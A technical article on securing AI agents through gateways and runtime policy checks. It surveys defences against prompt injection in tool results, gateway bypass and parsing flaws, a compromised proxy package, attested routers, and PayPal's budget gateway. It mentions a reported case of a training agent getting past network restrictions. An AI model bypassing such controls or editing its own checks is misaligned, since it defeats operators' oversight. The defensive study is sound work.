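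How much a proposed tool call shows the gateway depends on the tool. For `issue_refund`, the arguments show what will happen. For a shell command such as `python cleanup.py`, the effect depends on a file that the gateway can't read. Tiffany and colleagues make the same point about tools that run arbitrary code, and note that their own system works best with narrow tools. In their Toolathlon tests, they banned the Python tool for all agents and required their system's rules to restrict which terminal commands an agent could use. A company can also limit its agents by replacing a general shell with a few specific tools, although coding agents are much less useful without a shell.

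Some sensible rules concern only local actions. Palumbo and colleagues built one for GitHub's Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor that lets the agent push code only after a security analysis and a search for leaked passwords and keys have covered every recent edit. The edits and scans happen on the programmer's machine, so a gateway would have only the conversation as evidence of them.

### Tool calls in a streamed answer

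The shop can mostly ignore streaming when it protects its own tools. The model's proposed tool call may reach the agent in fragments, but the agent then sends the MCP server one complete request, which the gateway can check. The gateway can stop a call to a local tool only by checking the model's answer, so streaming matters in that case.

A script for this job would pass ordinary text on at once and hold back everything from the first fragment of a tool call until the call is complete. Network chunks don't line up with events, so it would also have to keep partial lines until the rest arrived. It could then join the argument fragments, parse them and apply the rule. If the call is allowed, the script releases the held events. If not, it is too late to return a 403, so the script has to replace the call with a short message. It also has to change the finish reason from `tool_calls` to `stop`,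 because the agent may fail on a response that is marked as having a tool call but contains none.

Holding back a single call barely delays an agent, because the agent can't run a tool with half of its arguments. The delay is noticeable when an answer contains several calls and the agent could have started on the first, or when a code editor shows a new file as the model writes it. The script is a bigger problem than the delay, because every provider's format needs its own version and a change in the format can break it.

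### Checks inside the agent's runtime

The agent's runtime is the program that calls the model, keeps the conversation and runs the tools. A check in the runtime receives each tool call after the stream ends and before the tool runs, whether the tool is local or remote. It also has the task's history in memory.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can run as a proxy or as a library in the agent. To use the proxy, a user points the agent's model and MCP addresses at Progent and doesn't need to change the agent's code. However, the proxy can't protect built-in tools that bypass MCP. The library can protect those tools, but a developer has to add a few lines to the agent.

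Progent's rules cover tool names and argument values, much like the njs script for rule D. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with attacks hidden in the text that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

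*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could lead *Progent* to relax its own rules. The approval step is meant to prevent that, but the 1.0% comes from runs that approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed review, so human review is practical for a personal assistant, though less so for a support desk that runs day and night.

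*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) relies on people to write the rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In one example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the runtime asks the user to confirm. The shop could use the same form to send refunds above $100 to an employee instead of refusing them.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, with a delay of milliseconds. They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules for robot agents. About 96% of the dangers those rules flagged were real, but the rules caught only 71% of all dangers, so someone has to look for the rules that a model leaves out.

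Kamath and colleagues add rules that depend on the order of calls and the state of the tools. Their system, Agent-C, checks each proposed call against everything the agent has done in the task, and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. It can also query a shop's records. One of its rules allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit-card payment to the PayPal account that a customer insisted on, even though its instructions included this rule.

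On the retail and airline tests, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, because a task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the rules.

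### Rule E in the runtime, and what it costs

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with a link from each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Operators write rules in Datalog, a language for logical queries. Adapted from their example, rule E takes three lines:

```
Tainted(e) :- OutsideEmail(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
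Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first line marks outside e-mails. The second passes the mark to anything that depends on a marked event, through any number of steps. The third blocks any refund that carries the mark. FORGE doesn't need a task number in a header, because it follows the links in the graph. Someone still has to specify which messages are outside e-mails.

Palumbo and colleagues also measured what a rule of this kind does to an agent's work. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks, five times over. In all the runs below, the agent also got a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

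| Protection | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| No consequential action after untrusted text | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Checks on where each action and its arguments came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The third row uses the policy from FIDES and is the closest to rule E. It stops nearly all attacks, but even without attacks the agent completes only about 40% as many tasks as it does with the reminder alone. The original FIDES also hides untrusted text from the model, so it may do better than its policy does inside FORGE. The shop should still expect a similar problem, because a customer's e-mail about a broken lamp comes from outside, and under rule E the agent then can't refund the lamp.

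The fourth row suggests a better rule, which allows an action after the agent has read untrusted text if the user asked for that action and its target comes from an acceptable source. The shop could permit a refund after the agent reads an e-mail if the order belongs to the verified sender and the money goes back to the card used to pay for it. An attacker could then at most get a refund on their own order. Checking this rule depends more on the shop's records than on the agent's history, so the refund tool could enforce most of it.

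Runtime rules don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. Palumbo and colleagues turned the company's written policy into Datalog for a customer-service benchmark, and the share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. These rules matched what the agent was supposed to do, and refusals that gave a reason helped it correct mistakes. In the AgentDojo runs, by contrast, the rules often forbade something the task required.

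The checks themselves took a median of less than one millisecond in the customer-service tests. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.9 seconds with the reminder alone, 7.7 with the checks on origin and 10.2 with the FIDES policy. Other ways of tracking data are slower. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that methods which run the model several times or replace data with variables are often too slow for agents that must answer quickly.

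CaMeL, another system that tracks the origin of data, changes the agent more deeply. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the agent's plan is a program in a restricted version of Python, and a policy layer checks where the data came from at each tool call. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects how many tasks the agent completes.

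### How far rules can follow a task

Sapien, the system that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, comes closest to enforcing rules about purpose. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, but no outside text, and writes down which sequences of calls would fit the request. To refund last week's payment, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only if both the recipient and the amount match a sender and an amount in that list.

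Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien under a harsher assumption than most. They supposed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and asked whether the rules would still permit the attack. They compared it with a list of permitted tools written for each task:

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
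| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon figures matter most for anyone who relies on tool names, because the attacks use tools that the task needs, and a tool list stops only a third of them. A gateway's ACL would probably stop fewer, since it is the same for every task. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's 1.0%, because in Progent's tests the model could also resist an attack by itself.

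With Sapien, agents completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and the short AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds instead of 12 to 62. Most of the extra time came from having a model write the rules first. A customer in a support chat would not wait an extra minute, so the shop would need to prepare rules for common requests in advance.

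Most of the attacks that got past Sapien on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text. In one of the test attacks, the user wants a summary of interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent writes to the right file with the right tool at the right time, so no rule about calls, arguments or sequence can distinguish the false summary from an accurate one.

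### The case for a check outside the agent

A check in the runtime works only if the agent's code calls it. FORGE's guarantee assumes that every relevant action passes through one of its hooks. Palumbo and colleagues wrote hooks for several agent frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, but FORGE doesn't observe network connections that an agent opens in other ways. A company whose teams use other frameworks would have to write more hooks, and it may be unable to add any to an agent bought from a vendor.

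Advocates of gateways reply that a check outside the agent's process doesn't depend on the agent's code. Uppala compares it to a database, which enforces row permissions itself instead of leaving them to each application. One policy file at the proxy covers every model and agent behind it, and the company can test and audit that file without reading anyone's code. An agent with a shell could also edit the files of a check on its own machine, a case that Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. A gateway on another machine is much harder for the agent to change.

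The argument is convincing for rules C and D, because the gateway can read the tool's name and the amount in the request that would carry out the action. It is weak for rule E, because the gateway would have to get the task number and the e-mail's label from the application, which it was not supposed to depend on.

A system can also combine the two approaches. FORGE evaluates its rules in a separate service that verifies the agent's credentials, and only the hooks are inside the agent. The shop could put rule E in the runtime and keep the $100 limit at the gateway, where it would apply even if a hook were missing.

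## Can the gateway be relied on as the checkpoint?

A gateway on its own machine is harder for an agent to change than a check inside the agent, but it can still fail in other ways. Security engineers judge such checkpoints by a standard that is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The main danger was a legitimate user who ran a hostile program on the shared machine. Anderson recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to reach data, programs or devices with a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

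- Every access must go through it. If some programs may skip it, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- Nobody may be able to tamper with it, because its decisions are worthless once somebody can alter them.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The US government's catalogue of security controls still contains these requirements in almost the same words, but CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that none of its standard baselines includes them, not even the one for high-risk systems. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, calls the concept an ideal that real systems fall short of. Irvine also notes that the concept doesn't specify which policy to enforce, so a perfect checkpoint could still enforce a bad rule.

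A general-purpose gateway doesn't fully meet any of the three requirements. An organisation can do a lot to prevent bypass and tampering, but much less to reduce the gateway's size.

### Keeping every call on the gateway's path

The support agent calls the gateway only because its configuration contains the gateway's address. If a developer changes that setting, or the agent can run its own code, the next call may go straight to the provider and skip all the shop's rules. To prevent this, the shop has to keep the provider's API key away from the agent and block the agent's other outbound connections.

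When the gateway alone holds the key, the provider refuses calls that the agent makes directly. This protects only the shop's account. The agent might still reach a model with a developer's personal key that it finds in a file, or through a web chatbot that needs no key. Tool controls can be bypassed too if the agent's machine holds a password for the customer database, because the agent can then erase a customer without calling `delete_customer`.

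The shop therefore also needs to block outbound connections. In Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run their services, the rule could look like this:

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: support-agent-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: support-agent}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels: {app: gateway}
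      ports:
        - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

The support agent can now open connections only to the gateway. But the policy can fail silently. Kubernetes accepts it even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce such policies, in which case it has no effect. Policies are also additive, so another team's policy for the same agent can allow connections that this one doesn't. The shop should test the block by trying to reach the provider from the agent's machine, and repeat the test after each change to the network.

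Neither measure is enough alone. An agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's network restrictions in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the support agent got through a gap in the shop's network rules, it would at least reach the provider without the shop's key.

The MCP server should also accept connections only from the gateway, for example by requiring a certificate that only the gateway has. Otherwise any program on the network with a valid token could call `delete_customer` directly.

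Companies often let some traffic bypass the gateway, and Anderson's first requirement shows why this is risky. Suppose the shop lets a nightly reporting job call OpenAI directly with its own key because the gateway slows it down. Anyone who can change that job can then send unchecked requests to the model, so the shop has to review the job's code as carefully as it reviews the gateway's rules.

A request can also go through the gateway and still miss the checks. An advisory listed by GitLab describes such a flaw in mcp-gateway, an open-source gateway for MCP from the Kuadrant project. One internal path relied on a value that wasn't really secret, and a request that took this path could reach any server behind the gateway without the usual authorisation and session checks. Averlon's *GHSA g53w w6mj hrpp* rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. Anderson found a similar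 weakness in a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but it suspended that limit whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf.

### When the gateway checks one request and forwards another

A check is useful only if the server carries out the same request that the gateway checked. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, examined this problem in the open-source proxy agentgateway. Guan writes that a gateway has to keep each argument in its field, let a rule tell whether it received the whole body, and keep a session bound to the server it began with. Agentgateway had failed to do each of these at some point and has since fixed the problems.

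When a gateway converts tool calls into ordinary web requests, a tool argument can change parts of the request outside its own field. The path traversal bug in Kong's MCP plugin looks like an example. Guan cites a researcher known as spacewander, who tested four projects (Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla) and found the problem in all of them. The affected parts included paths, query strings and headers. The four projects use different programming languages and HTTP libraries, so the likely cause is the conversion step.

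Agentgateway fixed its version of the flaw, CVE-2026-29791, in release 0.12.0. The gateway now encodes path and query values, so a slash in an order number stays part of the order number. It accepts only headers declared in the API's description, and it doesn't let an argument replace a protected or existing header. The fix has to be in the gateway, because once the gateway has built the wrong request, no later component can tell where the original values began and ended.

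CVELogic's *CVE-2026-29791* rates the flaw as medium severity, assuming an attacker could read or change only limited data. The damage to a particular company depends on the API behind its gateway. If the shop's API can also delete customers, a flaw of this kind could defeat rule C.

JSON can cause a similar mismatch without any translation. GitLab lists another advisory, for Envoy AI Gateway, in which two JSON libraries read the same message differently. The gateway could write out a new, valid message that named a different tool from the one an earlier check had approved. Parsing the body and writing it out again was a strength in the NGINX demonstration because the same script checked the values it wrote, whereas in the Envoy case a different component had done the checking. A company that runs two gateways in a row should therefore apply its tool rules at the last point where software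 rewrites the message.

A rule can also check an incomplete copy of the request. Gateways limit how much of a body they hold in memory, because an unlimited body could exhaust it. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave rules only the beginning of a large body, up to that limit, and did not indicate that the rest was missing. The server behind the gateway still received the whole body, so a rule that searched for forbidden text could pass a request that contained it after the limit.

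An attacker could exploit this, but ordinary use could also trigger it. The body of a model call grows with the conversation, so a rule might work for the first ten turns of a long complaint and then stop working, without the change appearing in the log.

Since version 1.4.0, the field `request.body` exists only when the whole body fits within the limit. If it doesn't fit, any rule that uses the field fails to evaluate. A second field, `request.bodyPrefix`, contains the beginning of the body, which is enough for rules such as a file type check. Rules A and D need the whole body because the JSON fields they depend on could be anywhere in it. On any gateway, the simplest precaution is to refuse bodies larger than the rules can read.

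The session flaw affected MCP versions before July 2026, in which the gateway keeps a connection to the MCP server for each session. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway took its access rules from the current request's route and its connection from the session, without checking that the two belonged together. If the shop had one route with strict rules to its back-office server and another with loose rules to a product catalogue, the gateway could apply the loose rules to calls to the back-office server.

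The advisory, GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, rates this flaw as high severity, with a CVSS score of 8.1. The flaw affected installations that used sessions and had several servers on different routes. Agentgateway now stores the name of the chosen server group with each session and refuses any request that selects a different group.

The July 2026 version of MCP has no such sessions, so this mismatch can't arise with clients that use it, but a gateway that still serves older clients needs the check. The new version doesn't remove the risks from translation or incomplete bodies.

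These flaws are a poor reason to rank agentgateway below its competitors. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, published Guan's review, and the project's code, tests and advisories are public. A gateway with no published advisories may be safer, or nobody may have examined it. Since spacewander found the same problem in all four projects, a buyer should ask any vendor how its product handles these cases.

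### Rules that fail to evaluate

Agentgateway's fix for large bodies replaces a silent gap with an error, but the error doesn't always stop the request. The result depends on which kind of rule the operator wrote:

| Kind of rule | Expression is true | Expression is false | Expression fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Gateway refuses the request | No effect | No effect |
| Allow | Rule admits the request | Rule doesn't admit it | Rule doesn't admit it |
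| Require | Request may continue | Gateway refuses the request | Gateway refuses the request |

The gateway applies a deny rule only if the rule's expression is true. If the expression fails to evaluate, the gateway ignores the rule and checks the request against any remaining rules. An allow rule that fails also has no effect, so it doesn't admit the request. Guan reports that agentgateway's documentation recommends allow or require rules wherever a failure must block the request. When there are several rules, a require rule is safer, because if one allow rule fails, another might still admit the request.

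Rule D shows how easily an operator can get this wrong. agentgateway's *Variables and functions* lists the fields that each type of policy can read, and the tool's arguments are missing from the list for MCP authorisation rules. Suppose the shop doesn't notice and writes this deny rule there:

```
deny: 'mcp.tool.name == "issue_refund" && mcp.tool.arguments.amount > 100'
```

For a refund, the first half is true and the second half fails because the field doesn't exist. The whole expression should then fail, and the gateway lets through a refund of any size. The configuration looks correct, and every test with a small refund succeeds. The shop could write the same rule as a requirement:

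```
require: 'mcp.tool.name != "issue_refund" || mcp.tool.arguments.amount <= 100'
```

This version is just as broken, but it refuses every refund. The same rules also filter the tool list, so `issue_refund` should disappear from the agent's tools. Somebody would notice on the first day and move the rule to a policy type that can read arguments.

A deny rule can also miss a request without raising an error. When a client sends the same header more than once, an expression in agentgateway receives a list of values instead of a single string. Comparing a list with a string returns false, so a deny rule that checks for a particular value doesn't match. agentgateway warns operators about this and provides other ways to read headers that always return the same type.

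An allow rule should specify the values it accepts. Changing "deny" to "allow" doesn't help if the condition is still negative. For example, a rule that allows every caller whose role is not "guest" would admit a caller whose role arrives as a list, because a list is not equal to "guest". The NGINX map of permitted tools and the njs function for refunds both specify the values they accept and reject all others.

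### What an intruder could do with the gateway

The gateway ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. In between, it holds every prompt, answer and tool call in plain text, along with the keys for the provider and perhaps for the tools. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, list four attacks that this position makes possible, following an earlier study of malicious routers:

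- It can rewrite a tool call before the agent receives it.
- In a command that installs software, it can replace a package with a malicious one that has a similar name.
- It can make such changes only under certain conditions, such as when a particular tool appears, so that an auditor's test requests come back clean.
- It can copy passwords and keys from the traffic without changing anything.

An altered tool call still fits the tool's definition, and the agent never receives the original to compare it with. The earlier study documented real abuse of this kind. It also tested client-side defences, including policy checks, anomaly screening and response logs, and found a way around each one.

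An intruder who controls the shop's gateway could change a proposed refund from $60 to $5,000. If the same gateway also sits in front of the MCP server, rule D gives no protection, because the intruder controls that check too. A limit inside the refund tool would still hold. The shop could also use separate gateways for the two routes, with separate keys and administrators, so an intruder would need to break into both.

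An intruder with access to the gateway's configuration can remove a rule by deleting one line, without altering any traffic. The gateway's management interface should therefore be on a network that the agents can't reach. A company that uses coding agents should also prevent them from approving changes to the gateway's configuration files.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers published two fake releases of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source proxy for model calls. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Both versions contained malicious code in the proxy that searched the machine for credentials and sent them to a domain that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. The code looked for cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, where many operators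 keep their provider keys.

The attackers appear to have got in through a security tool. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) traces the uploads to an access token exposed through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM also suspects Trivy, but said at the end of March that it was still investigating.

The releases were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March before PyPI blocked them. But LiteLLM asks anyone who installed or upgraded the package with Python's installer between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems, and operators should use that longer period. Some operators may have installed LiteLLM without knowing, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it.

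The official Docker image was not affected, because it pins the version of each component. LiteLLM's cloud service and installations from the project's source code were also unaffected. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. It later released a clean version, 1.83.0, through a rebuilt release process, and now signs its Docker images so operators can verify where they came from.

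An operator can reduce the risk of such an attack by pinning the versions of the gateway and all its components, and waiting a few days before installing routine updates. Security fixes are an exception because waiting leaves a known flaw open.

The operator should also restrict the gateway's own outbound connections. The shop's gateway needs to reach OpenAI, the MCP server and perhaps a monitoring system. If it could connect to nothing else, the program in the false LiteLLM releases would probably have found the keys but failed to send them anywhere. Separate provider keys with low spending limits would reduce the damage if a thief still got them.

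### Routers in attested hardware

Careful updates and network rules protect a gateway from outsiders, but the people who run it can still read and change everything. Xie and colleagues propose a router called AEGIS that prevents this. It uses an enclave, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter the program inside. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. The statement contains a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the program's image.

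AEGIS works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles plain text, signs it, and records it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The client reads the code, or has a coding agent read it, builds the program, and saves its measurement.
3. When a session begins, a small program on the client's machine asks the enclave for an attestation. It sends the prompt only if the measurement matches and the attestation covers the connection in use.
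4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider whose address is part of the measured program, and returns the answer unchanged.
5. The software outside the enclave identifies the caller, chooses the provider account and handles billing. It receives token counts, but no prompts or answers.

In the threat model, a malicious operator controls the whole machine outside the enclave, while the hardware, the provider and the model are honest. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tried the four attacks on it. All four worked against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. That result follows from the design, because the operator's software never holds the text that the attacks need. The more informative tests checked that the enclave forwards unusual requests byte for byte and refuses destinations outside its list.

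The delay is small for most requests:

| What Xie and colleagues measured | Added delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Small request | 5.7 ms |
| Request of 1 MB | 52 ms |
| Request of 4 MB | 183 ms |
| Opening an attested session, once | 12 ms |
| First token of a streamed answer | 19.5 ms |

Without an enclave, the same relay code adds 3.7 ms to a small request, so the enclave itself accounts for about 2 ms. The delay stays near its minimum up to about 10 KB and then grows, because the software encrypts every byte and carries it across the boundary. A support agent's requests would sometimes exceed 10 KB in a long conversation, but even the 52 ms for a megabyte is small compared with a model call of about a second. In another test, with up to 16 requests running at once, all 600 requests to three real providers succeeded.

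Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so somebody still has to read the code. To test whether coding agents could do this review, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the security rules in a copy of the relay. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Xie and colleagues rightly treat the test as a pilot, because a real attacker would try to hide a flaw from this kind of review.

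The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. From the sizes of the pieces in a streamed answer, an observer can work out the length of each token and reconstruct some of the text. This is especially easy for an operator, which can use its own provider accounts to collect examples for training the reconstruction. Padding the traffic inside the enclave would help, but the prototype doesn't do this. The threat model excludes attacks that extract secrets from the hardware, although researchers have carried out such attacks on other enclaves.

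AEGIS also doesn't protect against a dishonest provider or a model's bad decisions. If a stranger's e-mail causes the model to generate a tool call for a $5,000 refund, the enclave delivers that call to the agent unchanged.

The design also limits which rules a company can enforce. The software outside the enclave receives the token counts and a label for the model, so it could apply rules A and B. It can't filter prompts or inspect proposed tool calls, because it never receives them. Moving those checks into the enclave would make the trusted program larger and harder to review, and a filter that rewrites text would end the guarantee that the text arrives unchanged.

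An attested router therefore suits a company that uses someone else's router and mainly wants privacy and accurate delivery. The shop would gain much less, because it runs its own gateway and wants that gateway to inspect the traffic. It could still put an attested relay between its gateway and an outside router.

### Too large to verify

Anderson rejected the Honeywell operating system partly because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse and test completely. The trusted part of AEGIS has 851 lines. By a broader count from Xie and colleagues, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434, because it also converts requests and handles payments inside its enclave. NGINX, Kong and Envoy are far larger than either, even without their plugins and libraries.

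Testing can't prove that the gateway is secure. Anderson discusses teams of experts that tried to break into standard commercial systems and into others that had supposedly been modified for security. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't find a way in. The same is true of the test prompts and forbidden tool calls that an organization sends through its gateway after each upgrade. They are worth running because they catch faults that somebody thought to test for, but they can miss others.

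Nobody at the shop can verify NGINX, but a careful programmer can read the whole 20-line function that limits refunds. The function is easier to trust if the gateway around it does little else. Format conversion, fallback models, prompt filters and stored answers belong on the model route. The MCP route, which handles refunds, needs only a check of the caller, a list of permitted tools and the refund limit. The shop can run that route on a separate gateway with everything else switched off.

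Irvine notes that a mechanism for enforcing a weak policy may not be worth making highly trustworthy. If a prompt filter misses one attack in ten, verifying the gateway it runs on won't make it catch more. The shop should put its effort into rules C and D, which are exact and protect things it can't easily get back.

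## What does it take to run such a gateway for a whole company?

The shop has one agent, one provider and five rules, so a few lines of configuration and a short script cover most of what a gateway can do for it. At PayPal, more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of applications use over 100 models from several providers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway PayPal built for this traffic. Everyone who wrote the paper works at PayPal, so it is the company's account of its own system.

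When applications call providers directly, each one holds a provider's key, uses that provider's format and tracks its own spending. This works for one team, but in a large company nobody can reliably trace a call to the person who authorised it, switch providers without changing code, or set a budget for a whole department. PayPal first evaluated a ready-made proxy, which handled basic routing. At the time, it couldn't meet PayPal's needs for live voice calls, rules based on the caller's identity, budgets for people and departments, or cloud identities in place of stored keys, so PayPal extended Envoy instead.

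### Two ways to extend Envoy

Envoy passes each request through a chain of filters, and a company can add its own code to the chain in two main ways.

Envoy's external processing sends parts of a request or response to a separate service. According to Envoy's *External Processing*, the service can read those parts, change them or answer the client itself, and the operator chooses which parts to send. These can include the body, which NGINX's `auth_request` does not send.

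With WebAssembly (Wasm), a format for compiled programs that run in a sandbox, Envoy loads the company's code and runs it inside the proxy.

The choice between them matters most for streaming. Envoy's *External processing service (proto)* specifies that the outside service must normally send exactly one reply for each message it receives. A streamed answer can contain thousands of chunks. If each exchange took a hypothetical half a millisecond, 2,000 chunks could add one second of waiting.

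PayPal therefore put its decisions in an external service, which the paper calls the control service. The code has to wait for other systems anyway, because the decisions depend on information they hold, such as the caller's identity, the company's reporting lines, past spending and stored credentials. Translating between providers' formats requires only the text at hand but has to happen for every chunk, so PayPal does it in a Wasm filter inside Envoy. A second external service collects statistics from copies of the traffic, and Envoy doesn't wait for it.

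Envoy's documentation page *Wasm* calls the Wasm filter experimental. Envoy's *Wasm (proto)* warns of an "unknown security posture" and recommends Wasm only where the operator trusts both the clients and the servers behind the proxy. PayPal's filter processes answers from outside companies, so anyone who copies the design should test how it handles malformed answers. Dynamic modules, a newer way to load code into Envoy, are also under active development, according to Envoy's *Dynamic modules*.

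### One request from start to finish

Suppose the shop had a gateway like PayPal's, and Dana, one of its programmers, used a coding agent through it. A request from the agent would go through these steps:

1. Envoy holds the request until it has the whole body, up to a size limit, because the model's name is in the body.
2. The control service identifies Dana from an internal token.
3. It looks up the model in a registry and checks whether Dana may use it. An unknown model and a forbidden one both get the same 404 error, so callers can't discover models that the company is still testing.
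4. It obtains the credential for the provider, which Dana's agent never receives.
5. It checks the rate limits and Dana's budget.
6. It rewrites the request's path and tells Envoy to choose the destination again, because Envoy made its first choice before the service had read the model's name.
7. The Wasm filter translates the request into the provider's format. It later translates each chunk of the answer back and picks out the token counts.
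8. The filter puts the token counts in trailers, which are fields that follow the body. The control service calculates the price and adds it to Dana's spending, and Envoy writes a usage record.

NGINX's demonstration lost the agent's tools at step 7. PayPal's filter converts each format to and from one common internal form, so five formats need five converters instead of the 20 needed to convert directly between every pair. When the client and the provider use the same format, the filter usually passes the bytes through unchanged. It also counts request fields it can't classify, so a provider's new field shows up in the statistics before a customer complains.

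Translation still needs special cases. Google's Gemini models attach a signature to each tool call and require it back on the next turn, but some agents discard fields they don't recognise. PayPal's filter puts the signature inside the tool call's ID, which every agent has to return, and restores it before the next request reaches Gemini.

PayPal also had to rebuild its usage records. The control service used to send them through an in-memory queue, which lost records without warning when the queue was full, a machine shut down or a client disconnected early. The records are now kept in Envoy's access log, because Envoy writes an entry for every request, including refused ones. However, Envoy discards details that an external service adds to the log unless the configuration explicitly permits them, so the columns for those details were empty. Only a test of the complete system revealed the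 fault.

The token counts and the price both depend on the trailers, so if Dana cancels an answer halfway, the record may lack the price and the call may not count against her budget.

### How the gateway reaches a decision

PayPal first wrote its rules as ordinary code and then moved them to Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rules engine. A program sends OPA facts as JSON, and OPA applies rules written in the Rego language and returns a result. According to Open Policy Agent, the result can be any structured data, such as the name of the limit that a caller has reached. OPA is the policy decision point, and Envoy and the control service enforce its decisions.

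The control service gathers the facts and carries out the result, while the rules only compute it. A much simplified budget rule in this style could read:

```
package budget

default block := false

block if {
    input.enforce
    input.model in {"model-a", "model-b"}
    input.spent >= 500
}
```

If the service sends `{"enforce": true, "model": "model-a", "spent": 520}`, the result is `true` and the service refuses the call. The rule doesn't query a database or update a counter, so the same facts always give the same result. Engineers can test it without running a gateway, and administrators can preview the effect of a proposed change. When PayPal replaced its old engine, it ran both engines side by side and checked that they made identical decisions.

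The weak point is a missing fact. In Rego, a comparison with a value that doesn't exist is undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition has no effect. If the service left out `spent`, the result would be the default, `false`, and the call would go through. The illustrative spending rule that Sasidharan and colleagues print appears to have the same gap. PayPal refuses a call when the evaluation of an enforced budget produces an error, but Rego doesn't treat a missing value as an error. A second rule closes the gap:

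```
block if {
    input.enforce
    not input.spent
}
```

This doesn't refuse callers who have spent nothing, because zero counts as a value in Rego.

### The budget formula

PayPal records spending separately for each person, each model and each day, week or month. A budget sets a limit on a group of models for one of those periods. The share of the budget that a person has used is:

```
ρ = (1 / θ) × Σ c(u, m, ω)
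```

Here *c(u, m, ω)* is the amount person *u* has spent on model *m* in the current period *ω*. The sum covers every model *m* in the group, and θ is the limit. Once ρ reaches 1, a blocking rule stops further calls to the group's models.

Suppose Dana has spent $380 on model A and $140 on model B this month, and the two share a limit of $500. Her total is $520, so the gateway refuses her next call to either model. She can still use model C, on which she has spent $60, because the shared limit doesn't cover it.

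Dana could have passed $500 in two ways. The gateway adds the cost of a call after the answer, so calls in progress can overshoot the limit, as they can in Kong. Or the company may have created the budget after she had spent the money. A new budget applies to the whole current period, because the gateway already has the spending for each model and only needs to add it up differently:

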